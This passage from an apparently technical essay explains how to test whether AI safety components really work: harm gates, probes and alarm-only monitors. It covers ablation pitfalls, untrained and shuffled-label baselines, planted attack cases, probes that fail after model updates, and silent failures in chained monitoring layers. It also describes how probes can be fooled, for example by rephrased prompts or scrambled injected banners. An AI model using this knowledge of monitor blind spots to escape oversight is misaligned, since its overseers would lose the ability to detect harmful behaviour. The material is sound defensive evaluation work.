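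They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to supply the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 percent as much as resample ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from the choice of zero as the replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) similarly argues that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation as a check.

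A gate is easier to ablate because the rest of the system routinely runs with it closed. Holding the gate closed is therefore a normal condition, and the result shows what the system would do if the gate never opened.

### Backups that hide a removal

Removing a part can change nothing even if the part has learned something. The robot's contact head, for example, was accurate, but the system didn't use its output. A part that the system does use can also seem unimportant if other parts compensate for its loss.

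*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this behavior, known as self-repair, in language models. Disabling one attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, caused another to compensate by increasing its effect.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how other components compensate for ablated ones in a well-studied task. When a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and John gave a drink to someone, GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads (small units within the attention layers, unrelated to auxiliary heads) are largely responsible for this. With all three intact, the raw score for the right name exceeds that for the wrong one by 2.57. Removing them lowers this margin only to 2.29, so judging by a simple ablation, they would seem to account for about a tenth of it. But when they were removed, eight backup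 heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each candidate, first in the intact model and then after removing the main heads. They rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This recovered the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that looked only at the intact model. The method requires knowing which heads to remove before testing the candidates. When they started by removing other sets of three heads, which caused similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40.

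Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair on ordinary text, in several families of models. It was usually incomplete, varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes overcorrected. They attribute perhaps 30 percent of it to normalization, which divides the model's internal state by its size before the final prediction. Removing a component tends to shrink the state, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If the right token has a raw score of 15, a 2 percent increase adds 0.3, enough to hide the loss of a head that contributed 0.3.

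Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They studied four language models judging whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons supplied just over half of the verdict, while many other units pushed against them all the time. When the main neurons' signal weakened, this opposition weakened with it, which looked like repair. They describe each unit's contribution as a straight line,

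contribution = own + γ·λ

where "own" is a constant for each class of statement, γ is the unit's fixed slope, and λ is the strength of the main neurons' signal. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent, and at −1 it is what the opposite statement would produce. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at other strengths fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

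The same scale shows how zeroing can go wrong. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. The midpoint, 2, carries no information about whether the statement is true. Setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −2 for the true statement and λ = +2 for the false one. In both cases, zeroing produces a signal for "false" twice as strong as the false statement's own, instead of removing the signal.

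The two accounts of self-repair still conflict. Ahmad and colleagues also examined the name-completion task, and the seven heads that followed their law all fit the account of constant opposition. But Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups in the same model. Ahmad and colleagues tested single answer tokens on two tasks, so their law may not cover every case. On either account, removing one part at a time can understate what that part does.

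None of these experiments removed a safety component. A harm head that feeds a fixed gate has no later layers to compensate for its removal, but an adapter inside the backbone does. Redundancy between whole components is probably the more common problem. Suppose two monitors catch the same 90 of 100 attacks, and either one can block a reply. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both lets those 90 attacks through. The backbone's own refusals can hide a gate's effect in the same way, so a team should also test the gate on a version of the backbone that refuses less.

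### An unchanged average with a wider spread

An average can hide a component's effect, as with the plasma controller that Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues built for the DIII-D fusion device (*Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, 2026). The controller reads magnetic sensors and commands the power supplies of the coils that shape the plasma. During training, an auxiliary head also predicts how far the plasma's boundary is from its target.

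The controller doesn't use this prediction to act, so deleting the head after training wouldn't change the controller's behaviour. The head still learned its task well. In two experiments on the real device, the boundary it implied was on average 1.21 and 1.43 centimetres from the standard reconstruction.

Sorokin and colleagues tested whether the head had helped in training by training another controller without its loss. They evaluated both in simulation on 120 target shapes, with a fixed set of sensors disabled:

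| Measure | With the auxiliary loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.415 ± 0.138 | 0.414 ± 0.148 |
| Shape error (cm) | 4.0 ± 3.1 | 4.8 ± 5.5 |
| Episode length (maximum 250) | 249.9 ± 0.7 | 247.0 ± 21.0 |

Mean reward hardly changed, but the spread of episode length rose from 0.7 to 21.0 steps. An episode ends early if the plasma drifts too far from its target shape. If each shape counts once, an average length of 247.0 steps with a spread of 21 is consistent with a controller that completes nearly every episode but loses well over 100 steps on each of two or three of the 120. The paper averages rewards per step, which may hide these failures because an episode that stops early adds no further bad steps.

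Sorokin and colleagues conclude that the auxiliary loss stabilizes training. That's plausible, but they trained each version only once, and the spreads are across shapes, not across training runs. Another random seed might have produced the same two or three failures with the auxiliary loss in place. The example still shows that equal mean rewards don't mean equal behaviour. A safety component may be meant to prevent a few bad failures among many ordinary cases, so an ablation needs to report the worst cases and the number of failures along with the mean.

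### When removal exaggerates a benefit

Ablation can also make a component look too useful. Romanova and colleagues compared two ways of taking the user's history away from their news-sorting models. These are the average accuracies over three seeds:

| Training | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With history | With history | 79.4% |
| With history | History hidden | 74.5% |
| Without history | Without history | 77.1% |

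Hiding the history at test time lowers the model's score by 4.8 percentage points, but a model trained without the history scores only 2.3 points below the original. A little over half of the 4.8-point drop therefore comes from removing an input the original model had learned to rely on. The model trained without the history made better use of the article itself.

Replacing the history with a random user's lowers accuracy further, to 69.2 percent. This is 10.1 points below the accuracy with the user's own history, a drop more than four times the gain over the model trained without history. Much of the drop presumably comes from the wrong topics misleading the model, which Li and Janson call spoofing, so it probably overstates the value of the history.

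The exaggeration can be much larger. In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (2026) studied networks that label every position in a long sequence, such as a genome. Some blocks in these networks widen the stretch of sequence used to label each position. Removing these blocks after training hurt performance 8.3 times as much as training without them on simulated genomes, and 16.1 times as much on real ones.

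The blocks also contained normalization layers that used an average over the whole sequence, which gave every position a summary of the rest. Removing the blocks cut off part of that summary, while a smaller network trained from scratch still got it from its remaining layers. When Tian normalized each position separately, the two tests nearly agreed. A safety adapter with its own normalization layers could cause the same confusion, since removing the adapter would also remove the normalization.

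Removing a component from a finished system measures how much that system depends on it, whereas retraining without the component measures what the team gained by building it. Suppose attacks succeed 5 percent of the time with a safety gate, 40 percent with the gate forced shut, and 15 percent on a model that trained without a gate and learned to refuse more by itself. The current system then depends on the gate for a 35-point reduction in successful attacks, which matters if the gate might fail or an attacker might disable it. The gain from building the gate is 10 points, because the model trained without one learned to stop some of the same attacks.

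Retraining also has a weakness, because two training runs differ by chance. Romanova and colleagues found consistent gains of 2.1 to 2.6 points across their three seeds. But when they retrained one of their simpler models with the same seed, its accuracy changed by one point. Comparing a single pair of training runs would therefore be weak evidence for a benefit of one or two points.

### Checking that a gate has an effect

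A team can start testing the harm head and its gate by running the same harmful and harmless texts three times: normally, with the gate forced open, and with the gate forced shut. Every reply should become a refusal when the gate is forced open. If the replies don't change, nothing uses the gate.

If forcing the gate open works but forcing it shut changes nothing, the team can next check how often it opened on harmful texts in the normal run. If it never opened, the problem is probably in the head or the threshold. If it opened often, something else is stopping the harmful replies, probably the backbone's own refusals or another monitor, and the team has to disable those to measure the gate's own effect.

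The number of texts limits what the comparison can rule out. If forcing the gate shut changes no outcomes on 300 independent harmful texts, it could still change the outcome on up to about 1 percent of such texts, at 95 percent confidence. The result also applies only to the kinds of attack in the sample. A gate that makes no difference on crude requests may be the only protection against attacks the backbone has not learned to refuse.

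## Testing whether a monitor or probe has learned anything

A monitor that only raises alarms has no effect on the system's replies, so removing it and watching the replies reveals nothing. We have to test it on what it detects. Suppose the harm head in the running example ranks harmful and harmless texts with an AUC of 0.88. To know how much of that comes from training, we need to know what simpler or deliberately broken alternatives score on the same texts. Four comparisons cover most of the ground:

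| Comparison | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy with random weights | The score comes from the design or the backbone alone | Shortcuts learned in training |
| Copy trained on shuffled labels | The score comes from an error in the test | Shortcuts learned in training |
| Word-count or majority baseline | The score needs nothing beyond words or class sizes | Other shortcuts, such as format or source |
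| Retraining with new seeds | One lucky run | Errors that every run shares |

### An untrained copy

The April 2026 forum post *Zero-Shot Alignment* shows why the first comparison matters. It describes an adapter with about 4.7 million parameters on top of Phi-2, a small frozen language model. The adapter passes Phi-2's final hidden states through two kinds of attention and measures how strongly the results conflict. In one test, the model ran a simulated power grid, and its instructions cut power to places such as housing for the elderly without mentioning the danger. The adapter gave a warning signal at 14 of 17 steps with random weights and no training. *Zero-Shot Alignment* concludes that the design exposes harm that Phi-2 already represents and suppresses.

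That's possible, but the post doesn't report how often the adapter signals on harmless instructions. An adapter that signals at 82 percent of steps, whatever the text, would typically produce the same 14 of 17. The steps also come from a single scenario, so they are much weaker evidence than 17 independent texts.

An easy test is missing: one could run the same random adapter on a power grid whose instructions hurt nobody. If it signals about as often, it detects nothing. If it rarely signals, it does separate the two cases, and that ability comes from the backbone. In both cases, a trained adapter that signals at 14 of 17 steps would not be evidence that training had worked, though a team that had tested only the trained version would probably have called it a success.

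A random harm head can score above chance because it reads a real backbone, whose activity may already differ between harmful and harmless texts. It is about equally likely to score below chance, so one untrained copy isn't enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study in which a standard analysis found "brain activity" in a dead fish, gives a formula for comparing a result with B randomized copies:

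p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 untrained heads reach an AUC of 0.88, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 untrained heads, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The same paper mainly randomizes the backbone instead, then trains the probe as usual. It trains probes on BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test couldn't distinguish them at any layer from probes trained on 100 randomly reinitialized copies of BERT. A random network still preserves a good deal of information about which words a text contains, and that may be enough for this task. A harm monitor with such a result might still work, but the result would mean that the backbone's training adds little and that a much simpler detector might do.

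### Shuffled labels and word counts

For the second comparison, we shuffle the "harmful" and "harmless" labels among the training texts, train a new copy, and test it on the true labels. The copy should score at chance. *The Model's Tell* (2026) did something similar for probes that detect attempts to make a model leak its hidden instructions, and the AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.52.

A result well above chance would point to a fault in the test, but a result at chance is little evidence of what the real probe learned. If every harmful text contains the word "bomb", shuffling breaks the link between that word and the label, along with every other link, so a probe that only looks for "bomb" would pass. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video models, warns that some controls are at chance by construction, so they check that the test is set up correctly and shouldn't count as evidence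 on their own.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports both kinds of control for a probe that sorts texts into ten emotions. The probe scored 63.6 percent, compared with 10.6 for the shuffled copy and 10.0 for guessing. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the language model, scored 54.6, so the model's activity added 9 of the 53 points separating the probe from the shuffled copy.

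Shuffling labels can also miss texts that appear in both the training and test sets. If we shuffle only the training labels, a copy of the monitor or probe that memorizes them gains no accuracy on the true test labels. It's better to give each distinct text one random label before splitting the data. If 20 percent of the test texts are duplicates, a copy that memorizes perfectly would then get those right and half of the rest, for an accuracy of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 percent.

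Word counts are a particularly important baseline for harm detection, because harmful and harmless datasets tend to use different words. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on several language models and got over 98 percent accuracy on texts from the datasets used for training. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, usually scored over 95 percent on the same texts. The probes detected only 0 to 43 percent of the harmful prompts in two datasets not used for training.

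They then rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping the structure, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these. Paraphrasing the harmless versions removed most of the false alarms. The probes had apparently learned to recognize the phrasing of the harmful datasets more than whether a prompt was harmful.

Equal scores for a probe and a text-only classifier on an easy test don't prove that the probe uses only the words, since two different methods can both get nearly everything right. A harder test puts alarming words in both classes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest, which pairs questions such as how to kill a Python process with questions about killing a person. The best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.73, while probes on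 four models had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, so the probes did use something beyond the words. On a second set of prompts from other sources, the text classifier fell to 0.64 and the probes to between 0.67 and 0.84. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions.

The right baseline depends on which shortcut is available. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* studied an agent that operates a computer from screenshots, where attackers can place instructions in an on-screen banner. A probe separated attacked screens from clean ones with an AUC of 0.998. A banner of scrambled, meaningless text gave about the same score, and the probe couldn't reliably tell it from the malicious one. The probe may have used some of the banner's content, but the 0.998 AUC isn't evidence that it did. The scrambled banner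 exposed this problem, which a word-count baseline would have missed.

### New seeds

Retraining with new random seeds shows whether a result depends on a lucky seed. Alves and Vermeersch refitted their confidence head 100 times, and its AUC stayed between 0.87 and 0.88, compared with 0.80 for classifiers that saw only the text. This stability is expected, because a linear head with cross-entropy loss can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Seeds matter more for heads with hidden layers. Redrawing the training texts is a harder test of a linear probe than changing the seed.

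Another way to use seeds, which needs no labels, is to train two copies of the harm head from different seeds on the same frozen backbone and correlate their raw scores on varied texts. The scores should largely agree if training worked, but much less if neither head ever received a gradient, because they would then reflect unrelated random weights. Agreement alone doesn't prove that the monitor is good, because two heads can learn the same shortcut.

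### Selectivity and the debate over it

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might do well because the probe itself is powerful, whatever the backbone's activity contains. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they invented a control task in which every distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. Only a probe that memorizes words can learn this. They define

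selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The probes read ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large probe can memorize nearly anything, so its 97.3 is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

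Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject much of this. They treat probing as a way to estimate how much information the activity carries about the label. A probe's loss gives a lower bound on that information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so they argue for always using the best probe available. They add that the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table, so maximizing selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorizing, even though memory is part of knowing a language.

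Their position implies that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the model, because a model's activity usually contains everything that was in the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues accept this awkward consequence. People usually want to know how *easily* a probe can extract the information, and they concede that they have no definition of that. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures it by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activity. The count rises with the effort of learning as well as with errors.

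Some evidence suggests that selectivity, a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task, can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the language model itself reached 74.5 percent on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. This measure relies on the assumption that success on the control task comes from the probe alone, which may be false.

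Selectivity is still a standard recommendation, for example in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, but it was designed for words, which recur between training and test data. Whole prompts rarely recur, so if we give each one a random label and test on new prompts, any probe will score about 50 percent, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance.

Control labels for a harm monitor are useful only if they follow something that recurs, such as the source dataset or the prompt template. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position this way. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model when transplanted elsewhere, and states from early positions help more often. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an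 average of 0.28 AUC on one model and 0.26 on another, so position can't explain the whole result. A team could similarly shuffle harm labels within each source dataset. If a head trained on the shuffled labels does nearly as well as the real one, the real head is mostly recognizing where a text came from.

### Planted cases

A positive control is a planted case that a working monitor must catch. Very few are needed to tell a working monitor from a nearly dead one. Suppose a good monitor catches 90 percent of independent planted cases, and a broken one flags 1 percent of texts at random. These are the chances of a wrong verdict:

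| Planted cases | Catches required | Good monitor fails | Broken monitor passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.05% | 0.1% |

For example, with five cases the broken monitor passes if it flags at least two by chance. There are ten possible pairs, so the probability is roughly 10 × 0.01², or 0.1 percent. Five cases are enough for this question, and a team can run them every day.

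Other questions need more test cases. An untrained head might flag half of all texts, and it would pass the five-case test 81 percent of the time. With 20 cases and a requirement of 15 catches, the untrained head passes about 2 percent of the time and the good monitor fails about 1 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor catches more than 90 percent of such cases, it has to catch 29 out of 29. A monitor that flags everything passes all of these tests, so every planted case should be paired with a harmless text that has similar words and format.

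The planted cases also have to reach the monitor. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) audited a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an AI agent reads. The test code inserted an attack only if a free-text field matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it inserted nothing and gave no error. The benchmark counted 43 attack trials, but 39 of the attacks never arrived. A perfect monitor would have appeared to miss those 39, and a system with no defences would have looked fairly safe. Logging the exact text the monitor receives and checking that it contains the planted case would catch this failure.

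Cases from the monitor's own training data show that it is connected and learned something, but they can't show that it will catch anything new. *When Benchmarks Lie* addresses this by training classifiers of malicious prompts on all but one of 18 datasets and testing them on the one left out. Five planted cases from five unfamiliar sources are a much better test than five variations on one prompt, which may all succeed or fail together.

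### When the backbone changes

These tests check a monitor on only one version of the backbone, so a monitor that passes them all may still fail after an update. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (March 2026) trained a linear toxicity classifier on a language model's embeddings (hidden states scaled to length 1). They then disturbed the embeddings to imitate a model update, without changing the classifier. Its AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance, but its mean confidence fell only 14 percent, from 0.85 to 0.73. It made most of its errors with confidence above 0.8.

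A monitor's confidence depends on how far its raw score is from zero, in either direction. A disturbance can push a score from +2 to −2, which reverses the verdict but leaves the confidence unchanged. Average confidence is therefore a poor way to detect a broken monitor, and the problem can only be found by testing the monitor on labelled texts.

The size of the disturbance is much more doubtful. Sahoo and colleagues describe it as about 2 percent of the embedding's length, or an angle of about 1 degree. But their formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, so the noise has a total length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6. That is about 60 percent of the embedding's length and an angle of roughly 31 degrees. They also report a collapse when every embedding moves by the same small vector. Under their formula, this shift should barely change the ranking, because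 it adds nearly the same amount to every score. They caution that real updates may behave differently.

Real model updates seem to harm probes less. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

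A simple model makes this less surprising. If the scores of the two classes have normal distributions with equal spread, and their averages are d′ spreads apart, then

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the only change is a rotation by an angle θ, and the classes are equally spread in every direction, d′ shrinks to d′·cos θ. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a d′ of 1.81. A rotation of 30 degrees lowers the AUC to about 0.87, one of 60 degrees lowers it to 0.74, and it approaches 0.5 only near 90 degrees. Independent noise on each text is more destructive than a rotation that all texts share.

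But a monitor also needs a threshold, and AUC doesn't measure how well a particular threshold works. On the reasoning models, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38 to 68 percent of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, up from 29 to 42 percent. Thresholds also transferred badly between datasets. A threshold set to catch 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in the second dataset.

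Sahoo and colleagues want teams to retrain the classifier after every model update. Tsatsos's results suggest that this is often unnecessary, but teams can't tell from the angle or the confidence which updates are harmless. So it makes sense to *retest* after every change to what the monitor reads, and to retrain only if the test fails. Such changes include new backbone weights, a different number format, a new chat template, and any edit to the code that selects or averages hidden states. Teams also have reason to recheck the threshold when users start sending a different kind of text, even if the backbone is the same.

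The retest can be small if the aim is to catch a collapse. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless texts, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.04 to 0.06, small enough to easily distinguish 0.85 from 0.50. Detecting a drop of 0.02 takes roughly 750 of each, or fewer if the team compares the old and new scores on the same texts.

### Fresh probes

When an old probe does badly on an updated model, the model may no longer represent the information, or may represent it in a different direction. To find out, one can train a fresh probe on the updated model's activations with the same labels. If the fresh probe does well, the old one is out of date. If both do badly, the information may be gone, but the labels or the amount of data could also be the problem.

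The method works well when the signal is strong. In Tsatsos's study, fresh probes on the updated models had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.96, only slightly above those of the transferred probes, so the transferred probes were still good.

A much weaker case comes from the team whose Qwen3.6-27B adapter had silently failed to load. After fixing the loading failure, they trained a fresh probe at each of 11 points in the adapter's training to separate fabricated answers from correct ones. The fresh probes' AUC rose from 0.472 at the start to 0.528 after 200 steps, while the two original probes stayed flat. The team concluded that the model had learned something the original probes couldn't detect.

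An AUC of 0.528 is close to chance, and the starting value of 0.472 is equally far from chance on the other side, so if noise can explain the starting value, it can also explain the final one. With 100 texts in each class, the standard error near 0.5 is about 0.04. Each class would need around 850 texts for 0.528 to be two standard errors above chance. The smooth rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar models tested on the same texts. Their errors probably move together, so the 11 points are far from 11 independent results.

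The experiment also lacked a positive control. The fresh probe was at chance before training began, so there was no evidence that a probe could detect fabrication on this data. A shuffled-label copy at each checkpoint would have shown how much the AUC drifts without any learning. The model may well have learned something new, but these numbers are very weak evidence for it.

### Whether a probe has to find a cause

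Some researchers want a further test, a necessity check. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they remove it from the hidden state,

h′ = h − (h·w)w

and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If a probe for refusal has found what makes the model refuse, removing w should reduce refusals. If nothing changes, the probe may be reading something that merely accompanies refusal, such as a formal tone, and it could fail as soon as the two come apart. In one independent researcher's tests on refusal and sycophancy, several directions that detected the behaviour well failed this check.

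*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that a model may still need a fact even if removing the copy a probe reads doesn't change the model's behaviour. Suppose a model stores the same fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. If the model uses the second copy, its behaviour won't change. In Jiang's experiments on small models that track simple states, such as whether a string has had an odd number of ones, probes refitted after the removal recovered essentially all of their accuracy.

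Jiang instead keeps removing directions and refitting the probe until no linear probe beats chance or a fixed limit is reached, then compares the damage with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task, removing the probe directions reduced two pretrained models' above-chance accuracy by 71 and 89 percent, while removing random directions reduced it by 1 to 2 percent. Removing only a single direction had shown almost no effect on the same task. The new check is still imperfect, because at this scale the removal was usually incomplete, and information can survive in forms that a linear probe can't detect.

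Even a perfect necessity check only tests whether the backbone uses the information a monitor reads, which doesn't matter for many monitors. For example, a backbone that never learned to refuse can still represent whether a prompt asks for help with a weapon. A monitor that reads this information would fail the necessity check, but it would be useful because the backbone doesn't act on it. Similarly, the head built by Alves and Vermeersch only has to rank right answers above wrong ones, and it makes no difference to the gate whether the language model uses the same direction.

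Checking whether the model uses the direction a probe reads matters more when conditions change. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested predicted almost perfectly until the phrasing changed, and an attacker can change the phrasing at will. But finding a direction that the model uses doesn't guarantee robustness either, since an attacker may be able to shift that direction too. Tests on unfamiliar datasets and on harmless inputs that closely resemble harmful ones measure robustness more directly.

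For a monitor that only raises alarms, accurate prediction is probably enough, provided it holds on texts unlike the training data. A team also needs causal evidence if a component tries to stop harmful behaviour by editing the direction it reads, or if the team uses the probe's score to explain why the model acts as it does.

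## How an untrained component creates false assurance

A team can come to trust a harm head without ever testing it on harmful text. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The design includes a component for this hazard.
2. Training finished, and the loss fell.
3. The component has raised few alarms since then.
4. So the system is protected against the hazard.

The first three statements can all be true of a head that never received a gradient. The result is false assurance, in which a team trusts a protection because it is present, without evidence that it works. This can be worse than having no head, because a team that knows it has no protection is more likely to restrict the system or watch it closely.

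### Presence and a falling loss

The first statement only describes what somebody meant to build. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives an example from ordinary software rather than a trained component. A personal-assistant system built on language models had 827 automatic checks by the end of the study. For 67 of them, the program that ran the checks looked for their code in the wrong field of a settings file, found nothing and ran an empty string. An empty string raises no error, so all 67 passed for months. Wu found the fault only after deliberately breaking a rule to confirm that a new check would catch it, and seeing the check still pass.

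The second statement adds little. As earlier examples showed, the total loss can fall without the head learning, and even the head's own loss can fall while its score stays the same for every text. An observation supports the conclusion only if we'd have been less likely to see it with an inert component. A falling loss is only slightly less likely with an inert component, and the component's presence in the design is no less likely.

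### What a quiet monitor tells us

The third statement is more treacherous, because a dead component makes it true. Suppose one episode in 10,000 is harmful, where an episode is one complete task or conversation. A perfect monitor stays silent through 5,000 episodes if none of them is harmful, and the probability of that is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. An inert monitor is always silent. If the team started with a 10 percent suspicion that its monitor was inert, Bayes' rule gives

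P(inert | silence) = (0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.61) ≈ 0.15

So 5,000 quiet episodes should make the team slightly more suspicious of the monitor, though they probably feel like a good track record.

How much a longer silence should raise the suspicion depends on how common the hazard is, and the monitor may be the team's only way of finding that out. If the hazard occurs in one in 10,000 episodes, a perfect monitor has only a 0.7 percent chance of staying quiet through 50,000 episodes, so that silence would raise the suspicion to 94 percent. But if the rate is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in a million, the same silence raises the suspicion only to 19 percent, because a very rare hazard could also explain it.

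The monitor's silence reduces the chance that at least one of the 5,000 episodes was harmful from 39 percent to 6 percent. If the monitor were known to be perfect, the chance would be zero, so the remaining 6 percent comes from doubt about the monitor. More quiet episodes are a poor way to remove that doubt.

A few alarms don't show whether a monitor has learned anything. A head with random weights might, depending on its threshold, flag one text in 1,000, or about five in 5,000 episodes. A reviewer would find that all five were harmless, but a good monitor with a low false-alarm rate would produce the same result in a month with no harmful texts.

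A planted harmful case is far more informative than silence or stray alarms. Suppose a working monitor catches 90 percent of such cases and an inert one catches none. If the initial probability that the monitor is inert is 10 percent, one miss raises it to 53 percent and a second raises it to 92 percent, but a single catch lowers it to zero.

### Layers that multiply and layers that don't

Large developers usually combine several protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists model alignment, isolated environments, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. Suppose a system has three layers, any of which can stop a harmful case, and each misses 10 percent of cases independently of the others. One case in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three. If one layer stops nothing, one case in 100 gets through.

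A team usually doesn't know whether a layer is inert, so the more useful figure is an average over its uncertainty:

| Situation | Harmful cases that get through |
|---|---|
| All three layers work | 1 in 1,000 |
| One layer is inert | 1 in 100 |
| Each layer has its own 10% chance of being inert | 1 in 146 |
| One shared 10% chance that all three are inert | 1 in 10 |
| All three work but miss the same cases | 1 in 10 |

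In the third row, each layer's average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, so the chance that all three miss is 0.19³, or about 0.007. The fourth row is the main concern with trained components, because a team may well train three heads with the same script, and a single misplaced `detach()` call can disconnect them all.

Testing only the whole system is an inefficient way to find a dead layer. With one of the three layers dead, the system still stops 99 percent of attacks, so it has a 37 percent chance of stopping all 100 attacks in a test. Lowering that chance to 5 percent takes about 300 attacks. A handful of planted cases sent to each layer separately would expose the dead one.

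Some monitoring systems chain their layers, so that each examines only what the one before it flagged. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a monitor whose flags go to a second stage. That stage discards about 95 percent of them, and a researcher sees summaries of the most worrying cases that remain. Misses accumulate in a chain because a later stage can't recover a case that an earlier one dropped. If each of three stages passes on 90 percent of the real cases it receives, people see 73 percent of all real cases, but if one stage is inert and passes on nothing, they see none.

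A trained component may be the first layer of a monitoring system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes on the model's activity as layer 0, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, automated investigation and people. If the later layers examine only what the probes flag, they would have nothing to examine when the probes fail to learn and flag nothing.

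### Hidden faults in protective equipment

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for industrial plants have long dealt with the same problem. A shutdown valve can stand open for years, and if it seizes, nobody notices until it has to close. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, therefore defines a proof test. *Proof Testing* (Green, 2016) describes this as a periodic test for dangerous hidden failures, followed if necessary by a repair that makes the system as good as new. ISO 26262, the related standard for road vehicles, has a category for latent faults.

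The arithmetic is simple when faults are rare. If dangerous hidden faults occur at a rate λ and engineers test every T years, a fault stays hidden for half the interval on average. The probability that the equipment is dead when someone needs it is then about

λT / 2

With one such fault per 100 years, λ is 0.01 per year. Testing every year gives a probability of 0.005, and testing every four years gives 0.02. IEC 61508 sorts protective functions into four levels by this probability, and the less frequent testing moves the same equipment from level 2 down to level 1.

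Green also distinguishes a proof test from a functional test, which checks that the protection works as a whole. In the accompanying example, a controller reads two sensors, and either one can trigger the shutdown. If one sensor is dead, a functional test can still pass because the other sensor responds. A proof test therefore has to try each sensor separately, and a team should test each layer of an AI system separately for the same reason.

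Proof tests can also be imperfect, as Bell and Main (2012) discuss in *Proof Testing … the Challenges*. Suppose the yearly test can find only 90 percent of faults, and the other 10 percent stay hidden until engineers replace the equipment after 20 years. The probability becomes

0.9 × 0.01 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 20/2 = 0.0045 + 0.0100 = 0.0145

The test can't find a tenth of the faults, and those faults account for more than two-thirds of the risk. A harm head tested only with English requests for bomb recipes has a similar weakness.

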